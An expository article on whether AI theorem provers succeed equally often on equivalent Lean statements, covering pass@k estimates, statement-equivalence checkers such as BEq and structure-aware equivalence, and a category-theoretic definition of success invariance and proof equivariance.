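# Success invariance: do AI provers do equally well on equivalent formal statements?

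## Formal statements, AI provers and success rates

An AI prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs for another program to check. The checker is usually Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians state theorems and prove them in full detail. The same theorem can be stated in Lean in many ways. Success invariance means that a prover has the same chance of proving any two equivalent statements. The provers that researchers have tested so far are not fully success-invariant.

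Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, give this pair of statements as an example:

```lean
(n : ℕ) : (20 + 4 * 4^n) % 12 = 0
(n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ 4^(n + 1) + 20
```

Both statements are about an arbitrary natural number n. The first is that 20 + 4·4ⁿ leaves remainder 0 on division by 12, and the second is that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20. Since 4·4ⁿ = 4ⁿ⁺¹, these are the same claim. The claim is easy to prove. Every power of 4 from 4¹ upwards leaves remainder 4 on division by 12 (because 4 × 4 = 16 = 12 + 4), and 4 + 20 = 24, a multiple of 12.

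DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 64 attempts at each statement. It proved the first statement in 62 attempts and the second in 13. In another example, only the order of two numbers changes. In 63 of 64 attempts, the model proved that the greatest common divisor of 200000 and 20! is 40000, but when 20! came first, it succeeded in only 44.

Olejniczak and colleagues presumably picked these examples for their contrast. Over a whole benchmark, a random rewording lowered the success rate of the model's 7-billion-parameter version by 2 to 7 percentage points when it had eight attempts per problem. The first pair therefore shows how large a gap can get, not how large it usually is.

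### Lean, proof states and tactics

A formal statement has hypotheses and a goal. In the pair above, `(n : ℕ)` introduces n as a natural number, and the goal follows the next colon. Lean turns the statement into a proof state, which is a list of the remaining goals, each with the hypotheses available for proving it. The user changes this state with commands called tactics. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

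Here is a short proof adapted from the *Tactics* chapter of the tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, with the letters changed. Lean ignores the comments after the dashes.

```lean
theorem chain (a b c d : ℕ)
    (h₁ : a = b) (h₂ : b = c) (h₃ : c = d) : a = d := by
  apply Eq.trans h₁   -- goal is now b = d
  apply Eq.trans h₂   -- goal is now c = d
  assumption          -- no goals remain
```

The goal starts as a = d. `Eq.trans` is Lean's name for the rule that if a = b and b = d, then a = d. The first tactic applies this rule with h₁ as the proof of a = b, which leaves b = d to prove. The second tactic does the same with h₂ and leaves c = d. The third, `assumption`, searches the hypotheses for one that matches the goal and completes the proof with h₃.

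A small change to the statement would break this proof. If h₁ were b = a instead of a = b, the first tactic would fail, because the rule would yield an equation that starts with b while the goal starts with a. A mathematician would hardly notice the change, but the proof would need an extra step to turn h₁ around. A prover therefore sometimes has to adapt its proof to the wording of a theorem, and the question is whether its chance of success should also change with the wording.

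Tactics build a proof term, a complete formal record of the argument, and Lean's core (the kernel) checks that record. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic can therefore lead to a confusing error but not to a false theorem. This means each attempt can be marked as a pass or a failure without a human grader. Lean accepts `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal, with a warning, so a fair test has to count proofs that use it as failures.

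Most proofs also use earlier results. The main source of these is Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which holds about 285,000 theorems according to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib*. A prover has to recall the exact names and forms of the theorems it uses. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in failed Lean output into seven kinds. One kind is references to things that don't exist, typically theorem names that the model made up. Another is the failure of automatic tactics on algebraic expressions that they could not simplify. Errors of this second kind can depend on how an expression is written.

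### Two kinds of prover

A whole-proof prover reads the statement and writes the complete proof in one pass. For the theorem above, it would have to write all three lines without seeing the intermediate goals b = d and c = d. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the open models Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover work this way. The method makes good use of fast text generation, but the model commits to a whole line of argument before getting any feedback from Lean.

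A next-tactic prover writes a proof one step at a time. The model reads the current proof state and proposes a tactic, Lean runs the tactic, and the model reads the resulting state. In the simplest version, this repeats until the proof is done or a tactic fails. The probability of writing a particular proof is then the product of the probabilities the model gives to each tactic. If it gives the three correct tactics above probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, it will write that exact proof 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 65% of the time. In practice, most next-tactic provers, including BFS-Prover, use a search that keeps several partial proofs open and returns to the more promising ones, up to a limit on computation.

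A whole-proof prover takes the text of the statement as input, while a next-tactic prover takes the proof state that Lean produces from that text. Differences that disappear when Lean processes the statement therefore can't affect a next-tactic prover, but many differences remain. For example, a goal about remainders and a goal about divisibility are still different goals in the proof state. Olejniczak and colleagues, who tested only whole-proof provers, also note that next-tactic provers are harder to train and often perform worse.

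Some whole-proof provers also have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem informally before writing the Lean proof. This takes more computation. On one half of the benchmark miniF2F, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used an average of 395 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt without reasoning and 3,763 with it. On the hardware that Olejniczak and colleagues used, an attempt took roughly one second without reasoning and seven to ten seconds with it.

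### Success probability and pass@k

A prover of this sort samples its output at random, so two attempts at the same statement can differ. Write p(t | T) for the probability that the prover, on reading statement T, produces the sequence of tactics t. The success probability of T is the total probability of all the valid proofs:

s(T) = Σ p(t | T), summed over every t that proves T.

Any proof that Lean accepts counts as a success. Suppose that, for the theorem above, the prover writes the three-line proof 50% of the time, a one-line proof that substitutes the three equations in turn 20% of the time, and something that Lean rejects the remaining 30% of the time. Then s(T) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. For a next-tactic prover with a search, one attempt is one complete run of the search, and s(T) is the chance that the run ends in a proof.

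Strictly, s(T) describes a prover with particular settings. Olejniczak and colleagues fixed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, at 0.7. They cut off attempts at 2,000 tokens without reasoning and at 8,192 with it. A different temperature or a longer limit would give the same model somewhat different success probabilities.

Researchers cannot compute the sum directly because there are infinitely many possible tactic sequences. Instead, they run the prover N times, count the successes c, and estimate the sum as c/N. For the opening pair, this gives 62/64 ≈ 0.97 and 13/64 ≈ 0.20.

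Published scores usually take a different form, called pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts is a valid proof, averaged over the problems of a benchmark. For a single statement it equals 1 − (1 − s(T))ᵏ. The standard estimate from N attempts with c successes is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Take the second statement of the opening pair and k = 8. Of the 64 attempts 51 failed, so the fraction is

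C(51, 8) / C(64, 8) = (51 × 50 × … × 44) / (64 × 63 × … × 57) ≈ 0.144,

and pass@8 is about 0.856. (Putting 13/64 straight into the formula for a single statement would give 0.837. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the counting formula has no such bias.) For the first statement only two attempts failed, so any eight of them must include a success and the estimate is exactly 1.

The gap between the two statements shrinks from 77 points with one attempt to 14 with eight, and it is practically gone at k = 32. But more attempts don't always narrow the gap. Olejniczak and colleagues report a third pair, from algebra, on which the same model succeeded in 32 of 64 attempts at one statement and 3 of 64 at the other, a gap of 45 points with one attempt. With eight attempts, the estimates are 0.998 and 0.335, and the gap grows to 66 points. Pass@k scores can therefore understate or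 exaggerate a difference in success rates, depending on k and on how hard the statements are for the model.

Many of these tests are based on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems in Lean, split evenly into validation and test sets. A prover ordinarily receives each problem in one fixed wording.

On the test half, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning reaches 61.7% at pass@8 and 66.8% at pass@64, a gain of only five points from eight times as many attempts. The gain would be much larger if most problems had a middling success probability, so most of them seem to be either fairly easy for the model or close to hopeless, at least in the benchmark's wording. We can't tell from these scores how many of the hopeless ones would become easy if they were worded differently. Reasoning mode raises the pass@8 score on the test half to 71.0%, but it makes practically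 no difference on the validation half (78.1% with reasoning, 78.4% without).

### Where AI proving stands in late 2026

These scores are far below the best. In June 2026 Leang and colleagues reported 93.0% on the test half of miniF2F for their open 32-billion-parameter model, so the benchmark has little room left to separate strong provers. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 86.1% at pass@32, ahead of the 82.4% of the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters. Harder problems still separate the open models. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 93 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university student competition.

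The leading systems are stronger still. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and ByteDance's Seed-Prover had already performed at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranks first on Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, a public ranking on hard formal problems, with 264 problems solved. One of these is a theorem about cyclotomic integers (whole-number combinations of roots of unity), a topic well outside competition mathematics.

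The published tests of invariance mostly use open models far weaker than AlphaProof or Axiom Prover. The main experiments of Olejniczak and colleagues use the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and two early versions of Goedel-Prover, which score below 60% on the test half of miniF2F even with 64 attempts. Computing time is part of the reason. Comparing wordings requires many attempts on many versions of every problem. For one small prover without reasoning, this came to about 5,700 statements with 64 attempts each, which took four to five days on a graphics processor. Each attempt takes several times as long with reasoning, so the group tested reasoning models only on a smaller scale, with half as many attempts per statement. These experiments can't show whether AlphaProof or Axiom Prover would have trouble with the opening pair.

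## When two formal statements say the same thing

Success invariance compares a prover's results on equivalent statements, so it depends on what counts as equivalent. Definitions of equivalence range from very strict to very loose. In the list below, each line after the first reworks the first, and its comment names the relation between the two.

```lean
(n m : ℕ) (h : m = n + 1) : n < m        -- the original
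(a b : ℕ) (h : b = a + 1) : a < b        -- renamed variables
(n m : ℕ) (h : m = n + 1) : n + 1 ≤ m    -- definitional equality
(n m : ℕ) (h : m = 1 + n) : n < m        -- reversible rewriting
2 + 2 = 4                                -- provable equivalence
(n m : ℕ) (h : m = n + 2) : n < m        -- same proof idea
```

Identical text would be stricter than any of these.

### From renaming to reversible rewriting

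Renaming variables doesn't change the mathematics, and Lean treats the names of bound variables as labels. But renaming can still break an existing proof. If the proof uses a hypothesis called `h` and the new statement calls it `hx`, Lean will report an unknown name. Renaming is a weak test of a prover, because there are many other ways to change a statement.

Two statements are definitionally equal if Lean can compute both to the same term. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) lists the conversions Lean may use, which include unfolding definitions, applying functions to their arguments and evaluating recursive functions. For natural numbers, n < m is by definition n + 1 ≤ m, so the third line of the list is definitionally equal to the original. Lean's kernel accepts any proof term for one as a proof of the other. A tactic script written for one may still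 fail on the other. For example, the tactic `rw`, which replaces one expression with another, looks for the expression more or less as written and may not find it after an unfolding.

This grade depends on how the operations in a statement happen to be defined. Lean defines addition of natural numbers by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. So n + 0 computes to n, but 0 + n does not, because neither rule applies while the second number is a variable. Proving 0 + n = n takes an induction. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 are definitionally equal, but x + y = z and y + x = z are not.

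Olejniczak and colleagues use n + 1 and 1 + n to show what this means for proofs. Here is a pair of theorems of the kind they have in mind:

```lean
theorem t₁ (n m : ℕ) (h : m = n + 1) : n + 1 = m := h.symm
theorem t₂ (n m : ℕ) (h : m = n + 1) : 1 + n = m := h.symm  -- error
```

The term `h.symm` is the equation h turned around, which is the goal of t₁. Lean rejects it for t₂ because 1 + n and n + 1 are not definitionally equal. Putting the commutative law in front, as in `(Nat.add_comm 1 n).trans h.symm`, fixes the proof. So t₁ and t₂ are equivalent by any reasonable standard, but a proof of one may not work for the other. Some proofs work for both, though, and `omega`, an automatic tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, proves both theorems with the same one-word script.

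The step from n + 1 to 1 + n is a reversible rewrite. It uses a lemma of the form P = Q or P ↔ Q to replace part of a statement, and the same lemma used backwards restores the original. Mathlib has over 30,000 such lemmas that hold without any side condition, according to Olejniczak and colleagues. A few of them connect the two statements about 20 + 4·4ⁿ. One turns "leaves remainder 0" into "is divisible by", another rewrites 4ⁿ⁺¹ as 4ⁿ·4, and commutativity accounts for the remaining differences. Steps that lose information are not reversible. For example, a tactic can turn x > 1 into x > 0, but x > 1 cannot be recovered from x > 0.

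Li and colleagues work through a pair of formal statements of a problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Both state that the average of 90 terms involving sines equals 1/tan 1°. One multiplies the whole sum by 1/90, and the other divides each term by 90. Two library equations, one about fractions and one about dividing a sum, convert either version into the other. The conversion does not change the trigonometric identity, which is the hard part of the problem.

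That is how rewriting ought to work, but reversibility alone doesn't guarantee it. Mathlib contains the formula for the sum of the numbers below n. Suppose a benchmark problem is to prove this formula:

```lean
(n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, i = n * (n - 1) / 2
```

Rewriting the left side with Mathlib's own lemma is reversible, but it reduces the problem to the trivial statement n(n − 1)/2 = n(n − 1)/2. A test that uses reversible rewriting therefore has to exclude such lemmas or screen the results.

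### Any two theorems are provably equivalent

The obvious way to get away from the details of Lean's definitions and lemmas is to count P and Q as equivalent whenever Lean can prove P ↔ Q. This turns out to be far too loose. If p is a proof of P and q is a proof of Q, then the following is a proof of P ↔ Q:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (p : P) (q : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun _ => q, fun _ => p⟩
```

The left half turns a proof of P into a proof of Q by discarding its input (the underscore) and returning q. The right half does the same with p. Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore "equivalent" to 2 + 2 = 4. Yu, Wu and colleagues give nearly the same example, with 1 + 1 = 2, in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026), and note that both sides now have proofs in Lean. Li and colleagues pair the primality of 5 with the irrationality of √2.

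If success invariance used provable equivalence, it would require a prover to be exactly as likely to prove Fermat's Last Theorem as 2 + 2 = 4, which nobody wants. Provable equivalence is informative when P and Q are both open, because neither implication can then be proved just by citing a known proof of its conclusion, but it is uninformative once both are theorems. When mathematicians call two known theorems equivalent, they usually mean that each follows easily from the other. Making "easily" precise requires limiting how one statement may be converted into the other.

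The problem gets worse as provers improve. Li and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, try to prove that each statement implies the other in 104 pairs they had judged not equivalent. When the prompt didn't restrict the style of proof, the model proved both directions for 45 of the pairs.

The last line of the list at the start replaces m = n + 1 with m = n + 2. The two statements make different claims, but both can be proved the same way, by substituting for m and observing that n is less than n plus a positive number. This similarity is a relation between proofs rather than a looser grade of equivalence between statements, since any two theorems are already provably equivalent. Ineq-Comp, a benchmark of inequalities, contains variants of roughly this kind.

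### BEq: deriving each statement from the other

Most attempts to limit how one statement may be converted into another come from autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean. Researchers in this field need to check whether a machine's translation matches a trusted reference that may be worded differently. Liu and colleagues proposed a test called BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence). To check one direction, a program gives Lean one statement as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A language model with 20 billion parameters then gets eight attempts to derive the other statement from it. The model may use only eleven tactics, which include `exact`, `have`, `intro` and `rw` but not strong automatic tactics such as `omega`. A pair passes if both directions succeed. With no tactics allowed, BEq reduces to definitional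 equality.

The worked example is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements has an element other than 1 that is its own inverse. One version has the hypothesis `Even (card G)` and the other has `card G % 2 = 0`. Deriving one version from the other takes two lines. The first line converts one hypothesis into the other with `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma to close the goal. The second applies the assumed theorem. Neither line uses any group theory, which is good evidence that the two versions express the same claim.

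BEq was right on 90.5% of 200 pairs labelled by experts. All 19 errors were equivalent pairs that it missed. Some misses are inevitable because a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ. For the same reason, BEq's results can be inconsistent. It may connect A with B and B with C, but run out of attempts on A and C.

A more serious weakness is that `exact?` can find a proof of the target in the library without using the other statement. BEq guards against this by checking that the proof mentions the other statement's name, but Olejniczak and colleagues object that a proof can mention a theorem without really using it.

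Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the language model with a fixed list of strategies, so their version, BEq+, needs no graphics processor. To avoid the loophole, they allowed `exact?` to close a goal only by using the other statement. This restricted tactic alone recovered 30.9% of the equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif, their collection of 3,752 labelled pairs. The full list of strategies raised this to 48.3%, but some of those strategies end with automatic tactics that can prove a goal without using the other statement. Li and colleagues give an example in which one statement is the associative law for multiplication modulo n and the other is an identity about remainders of natural numbers. BEq+ wrongly accepts the pair because, in one direction, an algebra tactic proves the associative law without using the remainder identity.

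Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ on pairs of unrelated theorems chosen to expose the fault, and it accepted 94–96% of them as equivalent. Li and colleagues counted only 10 wrong acceptances among 238 on the ProofNetVerif test pairs, in which one statement is a machine's attempt to translate the reference.

### Certificates that separate hypotheses from goals

For miniF2F-rw, their collection of reworded miniF2F problems, Olejniczak and colleagues split each conversion into smaller parts. Suppose the seed has hypotheses C₁, …, Cₖ and goal G, and the variant has hypotheses C′₁, …, C′ₗ and goal G′. To derive the seed from the variant, one proves

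- each C′ᵢ from C₁, …, Cₖ, and
- G from G′.

The variant's hypotheses hold, so the variant gives G′, and G follows from G′. These steps form a certificate that turns any proof of the variant into a proof of the seed.

Their example is a miniF2F problem called mathd_algebra_405, which asks how many positive whole numbers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The answer is two, because x = 1 gives 9, x = 2 gives 16 and x = 3 already gives 25. In Lean, S is the finite set of solutions and `S.card` is its size. The variant writes the inequality as (x + 2)² < 20 and turns the goal around. In condensed form, with simpler names, the derivation of the seed looks like this:

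```lean
theorem seed (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ x ^ 2 + 4 * x + 4 < 20) :
    S.card = 2 := by
  have h' : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ (x + 2) ^ 2 < 20 := factor S h
  have g' : 2 = S.card := variant S h'
  exact g'.symm
```

`factor` stands for a short separate proof that the two inequalities agree, and `variant` is the reworded theorem, which Lean takes on trust for the moment. The other direction has the same shape:

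```lean
theorem variant (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h' : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ (x + 2) ^ 2 < 20) :
    2 = S.card := by
  have h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ x ^ 2 + 4 * x + 4 < 20 := expand S h'
  have g : S.card = 2 := seed S h
  exact g.symm
```

The only mathematics in either derivation is (x + 2)² = x² + 4x + 4 and the symmetry of equality. Neither derivation counts the elements of S.

The split works well in this case because the step from one goal to the other has no access to the hypotheses. For an arbitrary set S, S.card = 2 doesn't follow from an unrelated truth such as 2 + 2 = 4, so the proof has to use g′. But this depends on S being arbitrary, and some theorems, such as the pair about the greatest common divisor of 200000 and 20!, have no variables or hypotheses. A certificate for that pair consists of a proof of G from G′ and a proof of G′ from G. In the published example, the first tactics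 that Olejniczak and colleagues try on the goal step are `decide` and `native_decide`, which compute whether a goal is true. If the computation succeeds, the proof doesn't use G′, and 2 + 2 = 4 could have taken its place. They write that their decomposition enforces semantic correctness, which is too strong for theorems like this one. The actual safeguard against unrelated pairs in miniF2F-rw is that its variants began as deliberate rewordings and people checked them.

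The split also excludes some valid equivalences. Suppose x, y and z are real numbers and one hypothesis is x ≠ 0. Then the goals xy = xz and y = z are equivalent, but only because of that hypothesis, which the goal step cannot use. The split excludes contraposition too, which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P", because it moves statements between the hypotheses and the goal.

### Newer equivalence checkers

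A certificate in both directions shows that the two statements have equivalent hypotheses and, separately, equivalent goals. Yu and colleagues arrived at the same condition and made it half of their definition of structure-aware equivalence. The other half covers statements without hypotheses. Their goals must contain the same relation sign (or its mirror image, such as > for <), and the expressions on the two sides must be provably equal in pairs. This rules out the match between Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2. Yu and colleagues' checker, which is based on this definition, accepted none of the unrelated pairs that BEq+ had accepted.

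The rule is strict, however. It treats a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 as different statements, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It would also treat the two statements about 20 + 4·4ⁿ as different, because one goal is an equation and the other is a divisibility claim. Yet it is still too loose for identities. Whenever a = b is a theorem, the rule treats it as equivalent to b = b. For example, the claim that the greatest common divisor of 200000 and 20! is 40000 counts as equivalent to 40000 = 40000.

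Li and colleagues instead specify which steps a conversion may take. Two statements are equivalent in their sense if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, for example by reordering the parts of an "and";
- rewriting with an equation or a biconditional from the library;
- changing variables;
- weakening a statement, for example by dropping one part of an "and".

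Li and colleagues' programs then examine the proof term that Lean checks, rather than the tactic script, to see whether the proof uses the assumed statement. On the ProofNetVerif test pairs, their automatic search accepted no pairs wrongly and found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs, against 61.8% for BEq+. These figures use labels that Li and colleagues had revised, and they reviewed 88 of the 102 changed labels because their own programs had failed to match the pair. With the original labels, the lead is about the same (51.4% against 48.8%), but both methods miss about half of the equivalent pairs.

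With nearly nine times as much processor time, this search certified at most three more pairs out of 407. But when GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the derivations and a program audited them, the number of certified pairs rose from 266 to 330, and the audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. Li and colleagues still describe an acceptance as evidence of faithful rewording, not proof of it. Some library equations hold only under side conditions, and a library proof of such a condition can bring in outside content.

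Other recent systems use variants of BEq. *ITPEval* (2026) checks translations from one proof assistant to another with a fixed-tactic version. *ProofBridge* (2025) tries definitional equality before anything looser. *AIProver* (2026) first tests whether automation can prove either statement alone, and if so, counts both directions as failed. This precaution is sensible for judging translations but would not suit a test of provers. Most statements in such a test are provable, so with strong enough automation the rule would reject nearly every pair.

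### When the encoding changes

The hardest cases are variants that use a different mathematical object for the same purpose. In Mathlib, `Finset.range (n + 1)` is the set {0, …, n} and `Finset.Icc 1 n` is {1, …, n}. Summing i² over either set gives the same result, since the extra term is 0² = 0. Summing 2ⁱ gives different results, since the extra term is 2⁰ = 1, although the swap looks just as harmless there.

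The two sums of squares are not definitionally equal for a variable n, but a few rewriting steps connect them, including one that splits off the i = 0 term and renumbers the rest. Automatic checkers can fail to find even steps like these. One machine-written version of the olympiad problem with the 90 sines renumbers the sum and moves the division, and the search by Li and colleagues could not match it to the reference.

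Subtraction is easier to get wrong. Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0 in ℕ. The equation a − b + b = a is therefore true for all integers but false for some natural numbers. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, the left side is 3. The two goals have identical text and differ only in the declared type of a and b. Checking that each statement implies the other catches this mistake, because a true statement cannot imply a false one.

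It may not catch the following change, in which both versions are true:

```lean
(a b : ℕ) : a ≤ a - b + b
(a b : ℕ) : (a : ℤ) ≤ a - b + b
```

The upper line uses arithmetic in ℕ, where a − b + b is the larger of a and b. In the lower line, `(a : ℤ)` moves everything to the integers, where a − b + b is just a. The upper goal is therefore a ≤ max(a, b), and the lower one is a ≤ a. `omega` proves each of them, so a certificate would succeed in both directions even though the content has changed. Structure-aware equivalence separates the two, but only because it never compares expressions of different types, so it also rejects harmless changes of number system.

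A statement about natural numbers can be restated over the integers without changing its meaning. Let P be a property of integers. "P holds for every natural number n, viewed as an integer" and "P holds for every integer z with 0 ≤ z" are the same claim. Li and colleagues derive the second from the first by substituting for n the natural number that corresponds to z, then applying the lemma that converting this number back to an integer gives z if 0 ≤ z. The condition 0 ≤ z keeps the meaning the same, and for subtraction the corresponding condition is b ≤ a, under which the natural-number and integer versions of a − b agree.

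Mistakes of this sort are common. Li and colleagues cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found altered number domains, missing hypotheses and vacuous statements. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 of the 371 Lean 4 statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. In these cases the formal statements didn't match the original English, but anyone who rewords a formal statement can make the same mistakes.

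Two theorems can also have identical text but different meanings if their files define terms such as "formula" or "proof tree" differently. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares definitions as well as theorems when evaluating translations of a whole textbook. Its checker accepts either definitional equality or a proof by `grind`, an automatic tactic, for theorem statements and the bodies of definitions. It accepts only definitional equality for the constructors of a new data type, which are the basic ways of building its elements. A translation that lists a constructor's arguments in a different order would fail, although the mathematics would be the same.

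## Success invariance and proof equivariance

Olejniczak and colleagues base success invariance on Lean tactics, treating two statements as equivalent if permitted tactics can turn each into the other. They also define proof equivariance, which concerns the proofs a prover writes rather than how often it succeeds.

### Statements as objects, tactics as arrows

There are two common ways to state that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every n:

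```lean
theorem closed : ∀ n : ℕ, 12 ∣ 4^(n + 1) + 20
theorem opened (n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ 4^(n + 1) + 20
```

The initial proof state of `closed` has no hypotheses, and its goal is the whole formula. The tactic `intro n` moves n from the goal to the hypotheses, which gives exactly the initial state of `opened`. The tactic `revert n` moves it back. According to the Lean community's *Basic tactics / assumptions*, `revert` is the inverse of `intro`.

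We can picture each statement as a point and each of these tactics as an arrow from one point to the other. In general, let L(T) be the initial proof state of a statement T, and let t be a sequence of tactics. There is an arrow t from T to T′ whenever running t on L(T) produces L(T′). We can then prove T by running t followed by any proof of T′.

An arrow from T to T′ followed by an arrow from T′ to T″ gives an arrow from T to T″, and the empty tactic sequence is an arrow from each statement to itself. Objects with arrows that combine in this way form a category. Olejniczak and colleagues call a category R a "rewriting category" if its objects are all Lean statements and its arrows are a chosen range of tactic sequences. The range might include every tactic or only a few.

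Statements T and T′ are R-equivalent, written T ~ T′, if R has an arrow from T to T′ and another from T′ to T. A prover is success-invariant with respect to R if

s(T) = s(T′) whenever T ~ T′.

Because arrows compose, equivalence is transitive. If A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C. BEq lacks this property because it depends on a limited search.

### Tactics that lose information

Machine learning researchers usually describe symmetries with groups. The rotations of an image are a typical example: every rotation applies to every image, and turning the image back undoes it. Tactics are different. `intro n` fails on a goal that has nothing to introduce, and many tactics cannot be undone. Olejniczak and colleagues give the step from x > 1 to x > 0 as an example. Here it is applied to a hypothesis:

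```lean
theorem weaken (x : ℕ) (h : x > 1) : x ≥ 2 := by
  replace h : x > 0 := by omega
  -- now h : x > 0, and the goal is still x ≥ 2
```

The `replace` tactic swaps a hypothesis for one that follows from it. Here the original statement is true, but the new one is false for x = 1. No arrow can lead back, because it would turn a proof of the original statement into a proof of the false one.

Unlike a group, a category can include one-way arrows like this. Success invariance ignores them, since it only compares statements with arrows in both directions. Olejniczak and colleagues briefly consider a stricter rule that would require equal success along one-way arrows too. They suggest it could be useful for a well-chosen set of tactics, for example to capture a model's ability to reduce statements to a form that `omega` can prove. For arbitrary tactics, the rule would be absurd. The tactic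 `exfalso` replaces any goal with `False`, which cannot be proved if the hypotheses are consistent. The new statement would then have a success probability of 0, so the rule would require the prover to fail on the original theorem as well.

### Proof equivariance

Suppose t is an arrow from T to T′, and write t;u for the tactics t followed by the tactics u. Proof equivariance requires, for every sequence u,

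p(u | T′) = p(t;u | T) / P(attempt begins with t | T).

In words, when attempts at T open with t, what follows t should have the same distribution as complete attempts at T′. This applies to failed continuations as well as valid ones. The condition also assumes that every opening has nonzero probability, since otherwise the fraction's denominator would be zero. Language models that sample from their full range of outputs meet this assumption in principle.

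One consequence is that if two different openings both lead from T to T′, the prover must continue in the same way after either of them. Olejniczak and colleagues illustrate this with two tactics that both establish 3x ≡ 1 (mod 7) as an intermediate result but prove it differently.

Next-tactic provers have this property if they sample one tactic after another without a search. Take the earlier theorem with hypotheses a = b, b = c and c = d and goal a = d, and suppose again that the prover gives the three correct tactics probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The first tactic leaves the goal b = d. Let T′ be the theorem with the same hypotheses and the goal b = d. The prover writes the last two tactics as a proof of T′ with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On the original theorem, it writes the first tactic with probability 0.9 and all three with probability 0.648, so the probability that it writes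 the last two after the first is 0.648/0.9, which is also 0.72.

To see why this always works, write m(t | S) for the probability that the model proposes tactic t in state S. Let the opening t consist of tactics t₁, …, tⱼ and the continuation u of tactics u₁, …, uₖ, and let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be the states they pass through. Then

p(t;u | T) = m(t₁ | S₀) ⋯ m(tⱼ | Sⱼ₋₁) × m(u₁ | Sⱼ) ⋯ m(uₖ | Sⱼ₊ₖ₋₁).

The factors before the × sign multiply to the probability that an attempt begins with t, so they cancel in the fraction. The remaining factors start from the state Sⱼ, which is L(T′), so their product is p(u | T′).

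This argument works only if the model's sole input is the current state. A whole-proof prover's probabilities also multiply, and the opening factors also cancel, but the remaining factors depend on the text of T and the tactics already written. For T′ the input would be different, and the prover's design doesn't guarantee the same continuations, because its input never includes the state that links the two cases.

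### Rewordings that a next-tactic prover cannot see

If two statements have the same initial state, the empty sequence is an arrow between them in both directions. A next-tactic prover cannot distinguish them, so it has the same success probability on both, even if it uses search.

Only small changes of wording fall into this group. In the following example, the file has switched on the symbol π as notation for `Real.pi`:

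```lean
theorem original (x : ℝ) (h : x = Real.pi) : 2 * x = 2 * Real.pi
theorem same     (x : ℝ) (h : x = π) : (2 * x) = 2 * π
theorem renamed  (x : ℝ) (hx : x = π) : 2 * x = 2 * π
```

`original` and `same` differ in the theorem's name, the notation for π and a redundant pair of brackets, all of which disappear when Lean processes the statement. So do spacing, comments and the difference between `(a b : ℕ)` and `(a : ℕ) (b : ℕ)`. But `renamed` has a different initial state. According to the Lean Language Reference, each assumption in a proof state has a name as well as a type, so the prover will receive `hx` instead of `h`. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover even a change of variable names.

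### How a search budget breaks equivariance

Most next-tactic provers use a search, and a search with a limited budget is generally not equivariant. Olejniczak and colleagues explain that the search may reach a state and never explore it. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, write the chance of finding a proof as a function of the whole configuration of the search, not just the current proof state. The configuration includes the states waiting to be explored, their scores and the remaining budget.

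Ousherovitch and Tewari also use a simplified model in which the prover retries each step until it finds the right tactic or runs out of tries. Suppose that T needs a conversion t and then a finishing tactic, while T′ needs only the finishing tactic. The prover gets two tries in total, and each try at either step succeeds half the time. On T′, the chance of success is 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. On T, if the first try produces t, only one try is left, so the chance of finishing is ½. Equivariance would require it to be ¾.

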